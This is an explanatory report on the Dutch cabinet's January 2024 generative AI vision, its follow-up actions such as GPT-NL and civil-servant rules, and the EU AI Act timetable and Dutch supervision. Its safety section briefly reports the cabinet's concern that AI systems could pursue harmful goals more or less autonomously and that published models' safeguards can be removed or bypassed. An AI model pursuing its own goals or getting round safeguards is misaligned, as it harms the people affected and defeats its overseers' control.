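# The Dutch government-wide vision on generative AI (January 2024)

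## Where the vision came from and what it says

The *Overheidsbrede visie Generatieve AI* ("government-wide vision on generative AI") is a policy paper of about fifty pages that the Dutch cabinet sent to the House of Representatives on 18 January 2024. It describes what systems such as ChatGPT can do, weighs their opportunities against their risks, sets out four principles for developing and using them, and announces actions for ministries and other public bodies.

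Generative AI is AI that produces new content, such as text, images, sound, video or computer code, usually in response to a written instruction. Developers build it in three phases. First, in pre-training, a model learns patterns from very large amounts of data, which produces a rough base model not yet fit for general use. Developers then fine-tune the model to follow instructions, often with the help of people who rate its answers for helpfulness, honesty and safety (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Finally they release it, and a company with enough computing power can serve millions of users at once. A model trained this way on text to process and produce language is called a large language model. ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, runs on one. It came out at the end of November 2022 and had more than 100 million users two months later. According to the cabinet,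 more than 1.5 million people in the Netherlands used generative AI.

### From motion to policy paper

The vision began with a request from parliament. On 4 April 2023, Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski (2023) asked the government for an integrated view of the use, potential and risks of new AI products in *Gewijzigde motie van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Rajkowski*. They argued that products of great value to government work were already on the market, that AI also carried risks, "certainly within government", and that an earlier motion had dealt only with education. The official record of the vote, *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie* (Tweede Kamer, 2023), shows that only one small group, Groep Van Haga, voted against the motion.

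The same paper soon had to answer other requests too. The *Overzicht moties en toezeggingen*, an annex to the vision, lists four motions and one ministerial pledge that the vision and an accompanying study answer in whole or in part. One of the motions came from the MP Laurens Dassen, who wanted an analysis for each ministry of how AI would affect jobs, policymaking and ways of working. Computable, a Dutch IT trade outlet, reported that Prime Minister Mark Rutte expected such an exercise to involve a lot of bureaucracy and asked Dassen to hold the motion until the vision was ready. Dassen got only a partial answer, because the chapter on impact covers the effects by theme rather than by ministry.

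Work on the vision started in May 2023. Between June and November, officials held sessions with people from public administration, health care, employment and the economy. Officials and ECP, a Dutch platform for the information society, discussed ethical dilemmas with the media, higher education, health care and the police. Officials and the Netherlands AI Coalition, a partnership of government, companies, researchers and civil-society groups, asked residents how they saw the effect of generative AI on their lives. Ministries, provinces and municipalities took part through a working group. Nine organisations formed a sounding board: the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the trade union federation FNV, the employers' body VNO-NCW, the AI Coalition, the police, the Social and Economic Council, an association of IT managers, and the umbrella bodies of the provinces and municipalities.

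On 6 September 2023, cabinet members met at the Catshuis, the prime minister's official residence, to discuss how the Netherlands could position itself as a responsible testing ground for generative AI. They also saw a role for the country in the debate on military AI, since it had hosted an international summit on the subject in February. The text then went through several consultation rounds, three meetings of official committees between 23 November and 20 December, and a discussion in the full cabinet on 12 January 2024, according to the Dutch government's *Beslisnota overheidsbrede visie op generatieve AI* (2024), the internal note used to seek the state secretary's approval of the paper. Officials incorporated comments "as much as possible", but neither the note nor the vision shows whose comments led to which changes.

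The cabinet had asked the Rathenau Instituut, a public research institute that studies the social effects of technology, to identify the opportunities and risks of generative AI, evaluate existing policy and map out options. The institute's *Generatieve AI* (2023) concludes that generative AI amplifies known risks of the digital society and adds new ones. It repeatedly discusses the effects on democracy, arguing that the technology can make public debate and political decisions harder and that the growing power of a few companies weakens society's ability to steer digital technology. The institute's summary, *Risks of generative AI necessitate restraint in use*, warns that current and announced policy, including the EU's AI Act, might well fall short. It advises organisations, companies and citizens to ask themselves whether they can use generative AI responsibly.

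The cabinet accepted the warning about policy and cites the scan throughout. It was less keen on restraint, and its stated aim is to stimulate responsible experiments and responsible use across sectors. Timing may partly explain this. *Risico's van generatieve AI vereisen terughoudendheid in gebruik*, an article in the trade magazine Security Management, dates the scan to 6 December, the day the second official committee discussed the draft vision. Officials may have known the findings earlier, however.

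Three members of the cabinet signed the covering letter, the Dutch government's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2024): Alexandra van Huffelen, state secretary for digitalisation at the Interior Ministry; Micky Adriaansens, minister of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy; and Robbert Dijkgraaf, minister of Education, Culture and Science. They also wrote on behalf of the ministers of the Interior and of Social Affairs. The cabinet had resigned and was serving as a caretaker until a successor took over, so they left it to the next cabinet to decide on and pay for some of the new measures under study.

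The vision is a statement of policy and creates no legal duties, so a company breaks no law merely by ignoring its four principles. The privacy, copyright and equal-treatment rules that the cabinet summarises in the paper bind companies regardless of the vision, as will the AI Act once it applies. The Dutch government wrote in its English press release that generative AI "must be developed and applied in a safe manner", which can mislead because the Dutch principle uses "wordt" ("is").

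### Opportunities and risks

The cabinet groups the opportunities by three roles for generative AI, a division it credits to the Rathenau Instituut. As a production tool, generative AI can draft texts, minutes, designs and computer code, and government can use it to rewrite official information in simpler language. As a learning tool, it can explain difficult material, translate, and give pupils feedback that fits their own way of learning. As a problem solver, it can propose new molecules for medicines and new materials for batteries, or help shipping companies track their emissions. Most of these uses are possibilities, and the cabinet adds that productivity gains depend on conditions such as knowledge within organisations.

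The risks fall into four groups. The first affects individual citizens and consists of discrimination through bias in the training data, breaches of privacy and copyright, and the loss of skills such as critical reflection when people leave more of their thinking to a machine. The second is dependence and market power. A handful of American companies have the data, computing power and talent, and the cabinet considers it almost impossible for Dutch organisations to join them. The Netherlands does have one advantage, which is that it supplies nearly all the lithography machines used to make the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs more than 75 per cent of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them.

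The cabinet follows economists, who mostly expect no fall in total employment. But it foresees short-term unemployment, wider income differences and, for people who cannot switch jobs, long-term unemployment. Unlike earlier automation, generative AI may also hit well-paid, highly educated workers. In the covering letter, which is more pessimistic than the paper, the government says without further qualification that generative AI can lead to unemployment in both the short and the long term.

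The last and largest group, society as a whole, covers inequality, energy use, disinformation, military security, deliberate misuse and accidents. Democracy, which the Rathenau Instituut treats as a theme running through everything, appears mainly in this group, under the damage disinformation does to public debate and elections.

The urgency depends on how fast the technology progresses, and for this the Dutch government relies on two figures from the research group Epoch. The computing power used to train generative models grows by a factor of 4 a year. Algorithmic efficiency, roughly what developers get out of a given amount of computing power, grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. The government calls this "stacked exponential growth" but does not calculate the combined rate. Because better algorithms get more out of each unit of computing power, effective computing power grows by a factor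 of 4 × 2.5 = 10 a year, or a hundredfold in two years and a thousandfold in three. It doubles in under four months, compared with six months for computing power alone.

The tenfold annual growth is in what goes into training. It does not imply that models become ten times as capable each year, and the cabinet does not claim this. The cabinet does reason that models will become much more capable, because developers can train better ones simply by adding chips and data and will probably continue to do so. This argument holds as long as developers can get enough money, chips and data.

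The cabinet then discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as technology that performs at or above human level across a wide range of domains. It sees no scientific consensus that AGI exists, and notes that great powers and technology companies are investing heavily in advanced systems while Dutch and other EU companies lack the means to compete. The passage is short and thinly sourced, and the footnote to the definition cites a study of early reactions to ChatGPT on Twitter. The passage does not estimate when AGI might arrive.

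The cabinet is more specific about safety. Generative models are black boxes, meaning that nobody can trace how a model with close to a trillion adjustable values gets from input to output. As a result, developers cannot predict when a model will behave undesirably or unreliably, and they cannot verify that it has correctly taken on the goals they gave it. Both problems become more serious once models make decisions and act by themselves. The cabinet considers it possible that AI systems will pursue goals "more or less autonomously" in a way that causes harm. It also raises the possibility that AI will learn to make far fewer mistakes than people, in which case people should perhaps no longer do certain tasks.

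The other half of the safety analysis covers misuse. People could use a model to find weaknesses in computer code and then run large cyberattacks without human intervention. Generative AI could also help malicious people make new viruses. A footnote explains that the biotechnology already exists, and that AI would make it available to many more people by supplying knowledge and planning advice. Here the cabinet cites tests by the American AI company Anthropic. The discussion of extreme risks takes up only a few paragraphs, but it is serious for a Dutch policy paper from early 2024.

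The Dutch government's *The government-wide vision on Generative AI of the Netherlands* misstates how much water a chatbot uses. The official English translation gives "about 50 milligrams of cooling water" for a chat of 20 to 50 answers and equates this with a bottle. Fifty milligrams of water is 0.05 millilitres, about one drop, and a half-litre bottle holds ten thousand times as much. The Dutch text has the same error. The footnote refers to *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2023) by Li, Yang, Islam and Ren, a study that became known for its estimate of a 500-millilitre bottle per conversation of 20 to 50 questions and answers. The bottle comparison is therefore correct, and someone probably changed millilitres to milligrams and dropped a zero.

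Just before it, the cabinet also makes a questionable comparison, equating the 500 tonnes of CO2 from training GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, with a thousand cars driving a thousand kilometres each. That comes to 500 grams per kilometre, roughly three times what an ordinary petrol car emits.

The English edition contains translation errors. It translates "laagdrempelige beschikbaarheid", which means that anyone can easily access generative AI, as "low availability", which is close to the opposite. It also turns a warning that tasks may become poorer in content into one about tasks "becoming more entrenched".

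### The four principles

The principles address the risks fairly directly. The Dutch government took them from the "value-driven" approach already in its digital policy, which requires the government to protect public values such as privacy, non-discrimination, autonomy and transparency. Each principle describes a goal, and most of the actions serve more than one.

Safety covers misuse, accidents and what the cabinet calls systemic security risks, meaning broad disruption of society, for instance through sudden changes in the labour market or in the military balance between countries. The AI Act uses "systemic risk" more narrowly, for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Because one country can do little about such disruption alone, the cabinet's commitment is to argue internationally for audits of the most advanced models before their release.

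The cabinet's idea of fairness covers lawful development, equal opportunities, non-discrimination, transparency and a more equal society. It wants periodic testing for bias and decent pay for the people who label training data. When the government buys generative AI systems, it will set conditions on where their training data come from. The cabinet does not settle who is responsible if a model produces something harmful or illegal, which could be the developer of the model, the developer of the application, the organisation that uses it or the individual user.

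Human welfare and autonomy is the broadest of the four principles. The cabinet borrows the World Health Organization's definition of wellbeing, which includes the sense of contributing something meaningful to the world. It worries that automated contact will replace human contact, and that "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, will undermine autonomy. The cabinet considers the limits a matter for public debate, and the Rathenau Instituut was to hold a series of dialogue sessions in 2024 as a concrete step.

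The last principle covers both sustainability and prosperity. Generative AI should raise productivity, ease staff shortages and speed up research, in markets where competition works. The cabinet also promises that government will not use the technology if it does great damage to people and planet, but it sets no threshold for that damage, so it is hard to say what would break the promise.

The cabinet does not rank the principles, and they sometimes conflict, most clearly over open-source models. When a developer publishes a model's code and parameters, outsiders can study it, adapt it and depend less on a few large companies. This helps fairness and fits digital open strategic autonomy, the Dutch and EU aim of staying open to trade while avoiding risky dependence on foreign technology. The government follows the rule "open source, unless" when it buys or develops software, and it pays for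 GPT-NL, an open Dutch language model. But it also writes that users can easily remove the safety measures from a published model, and that such models may be especially vulnerable to attempts to bypass their safeguards. According to an appendix, publication does not guarantee transparency either, because the model remains a black box.

The cabinet says transparency must not come at the expense of safety. Internationally, it wants rules on when developers may release the parameters of large models. The two positions are compatible if the rules cover only the most dangerous models and exempt modest ones like GPT-NL. But the cabinet does not say how large a model must be for the rules to apply, so the principles give little help to an official choosing between an open and a closed model.

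Work raises a similar difficulty. The cabinet wants models to support prosperity by assisting people and, "where possible and desirable", taking over tasks completely. But it also wants to protect autonomy by preventing far-reaching automation from harming the humanity and meaning of work "(too much)". It suggests that employers and unions might help with this through works councils and collective labour agreements.

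## The planned actions and what became of them

The four principles leave many choices open, so the vision's practical effect depends mostly on its fifth chapter, which lists about sixty actions grouped into six lines of action. For each action, the chapter gives the principles involved, a time period and an owner, usually one or more ministries. Ongoing and new actions appear in separate tables.

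| Line of action | Example | Running or new | Period | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborate | Pilots with generative AI in public services | New | 2024–2026 | Interior Ministry, with local government and implementing bodies |
| Monitor developments | Advice from the Social and Economic Council on AI and work | New | 2024–2026 | Four ministries |
| Shape and apply law | Putting the AI Act into Dutch law | Running | 2024–2027 | Economic Affairs and Interior, with other ministries |
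| Build knowledge and skills | A guide for government bodies that use generative AI | Running | 2023–2024 | Interior Ministry, with local government |
| Innovate | Open Dutch and European language models, starting with GPT-NL | Running | 2023–2026 | Government-wide |
| Supervise and enforce | Supervised test environments for companies under the AI Act | Running | 2023–2024 | Economic Affairs, with regulators |

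Some actions are easy to check, such as a guide due in 2024, but many are not. Ministries undertake to "encourage" research or skills, and the period is often "ongoing". Several actions list "government-wide" as their owner, so no single minister is answerable for them.

The ongoing and new actions had funding, including 13.5 million euros for GPT-NL. The cabinet had no money yet for a third group, explorations of possible new policy, which it left to the next cabinet. One of these concerned a secure public facility for testing AI. The vision lists the explorations among the funded new actions, and readers can tell them apart only by words such as "exploring".

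Some of the planned explorations led to further steps. The Netherlands joined ALT-EDIC, a European consortium for language technology, in January 2024, the month the vision came out. According to the Dutch government's *Verzamelbrief digitalisering december 2024* (2024), a letter to parliament on digital affairs, three ministries had worked out three scenarios for the test facility by the end of 2024: using existing resources, investing more in European "AI factories", or starting such a factory in the Netherlands.

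### Rules for civil servants

The rules for civil servants give the most detailed example of how an action developed. On 11 December 2023, the Dutch government took a provisional position on the use of generative AI by ministries and other central government bodies, and it repeated the main rules in the vision five weeks later. A quick survey of eight organisations, including the tax authority and the Defence Ministry, had found many officials already experimenting with tools such as ChatGPT, and the organisations wanted guidelines.

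A ministry that wanted to use a chatbot, for example to summarise letters from citizens, first had to establish whether it had a contract with the provider. A contract allowed it to agree on what happens to the text that officials type in and to set conditions on the training data, whereas with the free version of ChatGPT it could only accept the provider's terms or not use the service. The cabinet had asked the state's lawyer and the privacy regulator, the Data Protection Authority (AP), for advice. They were worried that providers would reuse what officials typed and so expose sensitive information, that models might contain false information about people, and that those people would find it very hard to get it corrected.

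The cabinet concluded that generative AI tools used without a government contract generally could not be shown to comply with privacy and copyright law. It therefore barred them wherever there was a risk of breaking the law, unless both the provider and the user could show that they complied. Letters from citizens contain personal data, so in practice officials could not use a free chatbot to process them.

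A contracted tool still had to pass several checks. The ministry had to do a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), or a preliminary scan for one, to identify the privacy risks. It also had to assess the algorithm itself, for example with the IAMA, a set of questions about human rights. It then sent the results to its chief information officer and data protection officer for advice. The contract had to meet the government's standard terms for buying IT, and staff had to learn how to use the tool responsibly. These requirements applied to each separate use, so approval for summarising letters would not automatically cover drafting the replies. Pilots had to follow the same rules, as did outside suppliers that used generative AI in their work for central government.

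The cabinet correctly stressed that this was not a categorical ban. But it had put the burden of proof on users of free tools, and few officials could show how a foreign company had collected its training data.

In October 2024 the Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), which checks government spending and performance, published *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, an inventory of AI in central government. It covers all kinds of AI, so it does not directly test these rules. Seventy organisations reported 433 systems, of which they were using 120. For 35 per cent of the systems in use, or about 42, the result was unknown. No organisation reported a system that the AI Act would prohibit, but a few could not rule out having one. The organisations reported these figures themselves, and any that do not know what they use will probably report too little.

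The cabinet had planned to revise its position by the end of 2024. The revision came on 22 April 2025 and extended it to the whole of government, including municipalities, provinces, water authorities and implementing bodies. It started from the 2023 position but gave civil servants more freedom to use generative AI, under certain conditions, for handling permit applications, answering questions from the public and making decisions, according to Digital Government's *Government expands position on use of generative AI* (2025). The government kept the risk analyses and the support for open source, and added a preference for applications developed in Europe.

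The guide that the vision had announced for 2024, *Verantwoorde inzet van generatieve AI*, also came out in 2025. It shows officials what room they have to use generative AI. "Daily" uses with a relatively low impact include brainstorming, simplifying a text, checking computer code and making images for internal communication. An organisation can adopt these fairly easily once it has analysed them and the responsible manager has approved. Risk analyses remain essential for uses that deeply affect an organisation's core work or involve sensitive data, so the official with the citizens' letters would still need one. The guide also suggests using contracted systems to keep confidential data from spreading, and it requires that someone can always intervene.

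The guide is not binding and creates no new duties. It encourages organisations to write their own version, with stricter rules if they handle a lot of confidential information. It does not provide for central supervision. This gives more responsibility to organisations like those in the Court of Audit's inventory, which often did not know what their AI systems achieved. Organisations can also adapt the rules to their work. The province of South Holland built an assistant for its staff as a secure alternative to ChatGPT, and the municipality of Goes has a chatbot that answers residents' questions using only preselected sources, such as pages of the municipal website.

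MPs soon asked about the scope. The first question in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2025), of 29 August, was how the new position could also apply to outside parties that provide services to government. The 2023 position had explicitly covered these parties.

### GPT-NL

GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, was the cabinet's showcase for responsible innovation. The Ministry of Economic Affairs committed 13.5 million euros to it in November 2023, through a Netherlands Enterprise Agency scheme for applied research facilities. Three non-profit bodies are building the model: the research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI), and SURF, which runs IT infrastructure for education and research. TNO argued in *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023) that the country needed its own model to strengthen its digital sovereignty.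 The cabinet hoped the model would reduce dependence on commercial suppliers.

Work on the language model GPT-NL took longer than planned. In June 2024 the cabinet told MPs that the model would be ready that year and that the first applications could follow from 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024), a record of written questions and answers about the vision. TNO reported in *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) that training began only in June 2025.

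The choice of training data probably explains part of the delay. The builders use only data they have explicit permission to use, according to Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026), so they had to reach agreements with the owners. Early contributors included the Dutch central bank and the Utrecht archives. The news publishers' association NDP Nieuwsmedia joined them in 2025. Its agreement gave the builders access to decades of archive material from commercial news media, according to TNO's *GPT-NL Progress Report #2* (2026).

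In February 2026 the technology site Tweakers reported that GPT-NL was ready for use. CIO Platform Nederland, the association of IT managers, reposted the report in *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready for use* (2026), under a headline that quotes a description of the model as "the only language model that complies with the GDPR", the EU's privacy law. If this is right, GPT-NL avoids one of the main objections that the cabinet raised against other models in 2023.

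GPT-NL was "ready for use" but still unfinished. In April the Interior Ministry was linking projects with TNO to test the model and develop it further. In June the national library agreed to become a launching partner and began studying what it could use GPT-NL for. CENL's *KB Becomes Launching Partner of GPT-NL* (2026), a notice from the association of European national libraries, describes the model as under development. The first pilots are under way, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live*. The money has produced a working model, about a year later than the cabinet had told parliament it would. It is too early to tell whether the model will reduce dependence on American suppliers.

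### The advisory body and the validation team

The plan for a top-level AI advisory body also predates the vision. On 6 September 2023, State Secretary Van Huffelen wrote in the newspaper NRC that she would work on a "rapid response team". Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski (2023) described it in a new motion as a group of experts from inside and outside government who would keep track of the latest technology, respond quickly and preferably look ahead. They wanted an independent team by the first quarter of 2024. In *Motie van de leden Rajkowski en Dekker-Abdulaziz*, Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) also pointed to the Cyber Security Council, an independent Dutch advisory body, and to other European countries' AI advisory bodies.

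In the vision, the cabinet reduced this to an exploration planned for 2023–2024. By June 2024 three ministries had held many talks but had not yet decided what powers the body would have. Experts told them that the body should be in continuous dialogue with the government so that its advice would connect with policy. This is understandable, but hard to combine with the independence the MPs had asked for. The body's form also had legal consequences, because a body that advises on legislation or policy falls under the Framework Act on Advisory Bodies. The liberal party VVD already wanted the body to start by advising on a motion that the cabinet had declined to carry out, which called for a ban on disruptive recommendation algorithms. The cabinet replied that the body was still at the exploratory stage.

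The deadline in the motion had passed by then. A search turned up no later decision to set up the body or abandon it.

The government AI validation team already existed when the vision came out. It consists of software engineers who work with policymakers on tools for testing AI. The cabinet wanted the team to make the risks and opportunities of generative AI measurable by providing public benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and tools for detecting bias.

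MPs of GroenLinks-PvdA, the combined green and labour group, asked how far the team's powers went. The cabinet answered that it could not force developers to be transparent. The AP can do so when a system processes personal data, and the European Commission's AI Office would enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The team can therefore develop a test for bias but depends on others to act on the results.

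The team at the Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations has produced a toolkit for managing algorithms, which it documents on its website. The toolkit includes a registry of assessment instruments, a reporting standard and software for benchmarking language models, and it connects to the public register in which government bodies describe their algorithms. The site is undated, and it is unclear whether the team is still active or how many organisations use its work.

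### Reporting back to parliament

The cabinet had promised to report on the vision's progress by the end of 2024 and to consider whether new actions or policies were necessary. A new cabinet did so on 18 December, in about three pages of its collective letter on digital affairs. The letter listed what had happened under each of the six lines of action. More than 200 officials had joined a community for sharing experience with generative AI. The Open State Foundation, which campaigns for open government, had delivered a chatbot trained on parliamentary documents. Officials had applied for funding for three pilots, including a language model for Frisian.

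The selection was favourable. The cabinet did not mention the advisory body or the validation team, and it did not name GPT-NL, whose training had yet to start. On the need for new policy, it wrote only that it would connect its AI plans to the Netherlands Digitalisation Strategy, a joint programme of national and local government, and to other policy papers. The Dutch government's *Moties en toezeggingen afgedaan met Verzamelbrief Digitalisering* (2024), an official list, records the promise as fulfilled. That is fair as far as the deadline goes, but it became harder for MPs to check the actions against the original list of actions once they were part of a broader programme.

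The vision also promised a yearly monitor of generative AI in government. The Interior Ministry commissioned the monitor from TNO and expected the result before the summer of 2025. The first edition appeared at the end of that year, almost two years after the vision. According to Digital Government, it found 81 applications of generative AI, up from eight a year earlier. Organisations had already built 37 of them into their standard processes. Municipalities were ahead, using chatbots and internal assistants.

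Use has very probably grown a lot, but the tenfold increase is not a reliable measure of how much. The eight come from a 2024 quick scan of all kinds of AI in government, which found 266 applications in total. For TNO's *Overheidsbrede Monitor Generatieve AI*, researchers searched specifically for generative AI, through desk research and a survey. Organisations had also become less reluctant to talk about it, according to researchers quoted in TNO Vector's *Much greater openness and collaboration within government on GenAI*, so some of the increase may consist of applications that already existed. The quick scan may also have missed applications, since the Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government alone that year. TNO intends to repeat the monitor every year, and a second edition with the same method would give a much better idea of the trend.

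The cabinet asked the Social and Economic Council (SER), in which employers, unions and independent experts advise the government, to examine how AI affects work. It sent the request together with the vision. The request covered labour productivity, the amount and quality of work, which skills workers will need, and how to support them. The cabinet expected the advice in early 2025.

The cabinet published its reply to the SER's advice on work and AI, *Kabinetsreactie op het SER-advies over werk en AI* (2026), on 6 November 2026, more than a year and a half after that date but within the period that the vision had set. The cabinet assumes that AI will change society and the economy, and considers how to steer the transition responsibly. It wants the Netherlands and Europe to develop their own AI capabilities where this is necessary and promising, and it acknowledges that AI raises new questions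 about the quality of work. The cabinet's wider vision of the same month is a separate document.

### Audits and model weights

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs was responsible for the commitment to argue internationally for audits before release and for rules on publishing the parameters (or weights) of large models. A developer cannot take weights back once they are public, so an audit before release is most valuable for models with public weights.

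The cabinet listed the commitment as an ongoing action with no end date. It did not say who should carry out the audits, which models they should cover or what should happen if a model failed.

There are few signs of follow-up. In June 2024 the cabinet told MPs that it had argued for safety and interpretability rules for generative models, for example at the OECD and the United Nations. Such rules are related to audits before release but less specific, and the cabinet's answer did not concern weights. The December 2024 progress report covers neither audits nor weights. Later, in a response to advice on AI and foreign policy, the government wrote that it was developing an international AI strategy to make its efforts more coherent and to decide how ambitious they should be. It remains unclear whether Dutch diplomats have proposed audits or rules on weights in any forum.

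## How the vision relates to the EU AI Act

The cabinet wanted to argue internationally for audits. These partly exist within the EU, because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate those models and reduce their risks, though providers can do most of this themselves. The vision creates no legal duties, so the cabinet relies on the Act for nearly every binding rule aimed specifically at AI. Some parties in parliament criticised this reliance. The Dutch government calls the Act the primary legal framework for developing and using AI in the EU.

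The EU AI Act was not yet law in January 2024. Negotiators had reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, but the European Parliament and the member states still had to adopt the text. The cabinet's vision describes the Act in about a page. As an EU regulation, the Act applies directly in every member state, so Dutch law mainly has to specify who supervises compliance.

### The layers of the Act

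The Act sets stricter rules for AI that poses greater risks. It bans some practices, such as manipulative AI and the untargeted scraping of facial images, and allows high-risk systems under strict conditions. High-risk systems include AI in products that already need an outside inspection under EU law, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, recruitment, law enforcement and access to public benefits. Their developers must manage the risks, check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible.

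Most chatbots and image generators are not high-risk, but they are subject to transparency rules. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine or looking at a picture made by AI.

The Act also regulates the models that such systems run on. All providers of general-purpose AI models must give technical documentation to companies that build on their models and must explain how they respect copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by trying to break through their safeguards, and must reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises all these models.

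The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The cabinet cites fourfold annual growth in the computing power used for training. At that rate, a developer whose largest model is at a tenth of the threshold would pass it in about 20 months.

The cabinet has interpreted "systemic risk" broadly. In written answers of June 2024, recorded by the Tweede Kamer, it said that a model that consistently sends users to unreliable websites might qualify, depending on codes of practice that did not exist yet. The cabinet considered it self-evident that the risks would count as systemic if a model showed signs of artificial general intelligence. In a later written answer (Tweede Kamer, 2026), it added that far-reaching autonomy and the ability to operate other software and hardware could create such risks. But the AI Office applies these rules, so the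 Dutch interpretation does not bind providers.

### The timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The cabinet had correctly predicted the first two steps, but the EU later postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

| Rules | Period in the vision | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 6 months | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans from 2 December 2026 |
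| General-purpose AI models | 12 months | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are talking to AI | Not given | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content by providers | Not given | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 24 months | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 36 months | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

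The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act. The omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was that companies still lacked the technical standards that translate the legal requirements into working methods.

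The rules for high-risk uses will now start in December 2027, 40 months after the Act entered into force, instead of after 24 months. The delay covers AI in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Discrimination, one of the main risks in the vision, could do a lot of damage in these areas. Until the rules start, people affected by these uses depend mostly on existing privacy and equal-treatment law for protection.

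The omnibus also made the Act stricter in places. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

The vision was too optimistic about when European supervision would start. The cabinet expected it within the 12 months set for general-purpose models. The duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

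### Dutch supervisors and the test environment

Member states supervise everything except the general-purpose models. The Act gave them until 2 August 2025 to choose their supervisors, but the Netherlands missed this deadline. The cabinet published a draft implementing law on 20 April 2026 and explained to parliament the same day that it had accepted a delay so that it could design the supervision carefully (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, 2026). The vision had allowed until 2027 for this work, so the cabinet may still keep to its own schedule.

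The draft names ten supervisors. Wherever possible, organisations will deal with a regulator they already know. For example, the health inspectorate will supervise AI in medical devices, and the financial regulators AFM and DNB will supervise AI at banks and insurers. The AP will supervise most of the rest, including nearly all banned practices, the transparency duties and most high-risk uses. The RDI, the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, will be the central contact point and will coordinate supervision with the AP. Within the AP, AI Act supervision will be separate from privacy supervision, and a dedicated board member will have to consent to decisions about AI Act supervision.

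The draft adds no national requirements to those in the Act, according to Conventus Law, a legal news site. This continues the vision's approach.

The Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026) records many questions from MPs. The VVD said the cabinet had described its choice to spread supervision over ten bodies but had not given a reason. It also asked whether the delay could lead to infringement proceedings by the Commission. The Christian Democrats (CDA) doubted whether the AP could handle so many new tasks.

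Funding is the most concrete problem. In RDI's *Eindadvies Inrichting AI toezicht Nederland* (2024), the supervisors said they needed money to prepare while the Dutch bill was still being written, because the Act was already in force and had hard deadlines. The cabinet can send the bill to the House only after the Council of State has advised on it and the bill is fully funded. On 17 November 2026, three MPs noted in the Tweede Kamer's *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s* (2026) that the government had not yet reserved money for adequate supervision from 2028. They asked for an overview of supervisors' needs before the spring budget of 2027.

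Dutch supervisors have no formal powers under the Act until the law takes effect, so they can act only under other laws, such as privacy law. Companies and public bodies must still comply with the rules that already apply.

The Act also obliges each member state to set up a regulatory sandbox, in which supervisors help developers apply the rules to a new system before they sell it. The vision scheduled work on such test environments for 2023 and 2024. The original deadline was August 2026, but the omnibus moved it to 2 August 2027, according to the law firm VdA. The ten Dutch supervisors will run one sandbox for all sectors. It will offer legal and technical advice but no computing power or data, so it does not replace the public test facility that the cabinet was exploring.

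The VVD asked whether the government could designate the whole country as a sandbox. That would achieve little, because supervisors cannot suspend any rules in a sandbox.

### Example: a municipal chatbot

Suppose a municipality puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about waste collection and parking permits. A Dutch software company built the chatbot on a large language model from an American developer.

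The American developer has to follow the rules for general-purpose models, because the Act applies to any provider that offers its model in the EU. The developer must give the software company enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate the model and reduce the risks. A developer that released its model before August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply. The municipality does not have to check any of this, and the AI Office handles complaints about the model itself.

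As the chatbot's provider, the software company must design it so that residents know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The company must also mark the generated text in a way that other software can detect. The AP will supervise both duties.

A municipality has few duties under the Act as long as its chatbot only gives information. However, if it has a chatbot built and offers it under its own name, it can count as the provider, which makes it responsible for telling residents that they are talking to a machine. The municipality keeps this legal responsibility even if its contract with the software company divides the work between them.

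If a municipality lets a chatbot assess who qualifies for income support, the AI Act treats this as a high-risk use. From December 2027, the municipality will have to arrange human oversight and assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the chatbot this way.

Other laws already limit this use. Under EU privacy law, people generally have the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with legal consequences. Dutch law makes an exception for simple, high-volume decisions that require almost no judgement, and the cabinet gives speeding fines as an example. Decisions about income support would be hard to fit within this exception because they often depend on someone's personal circumstances. Administrative law also requires the municipality to prepare its decisions carefully and give reasons for them, which is difficult if nobody can explain how the model reached its answer.

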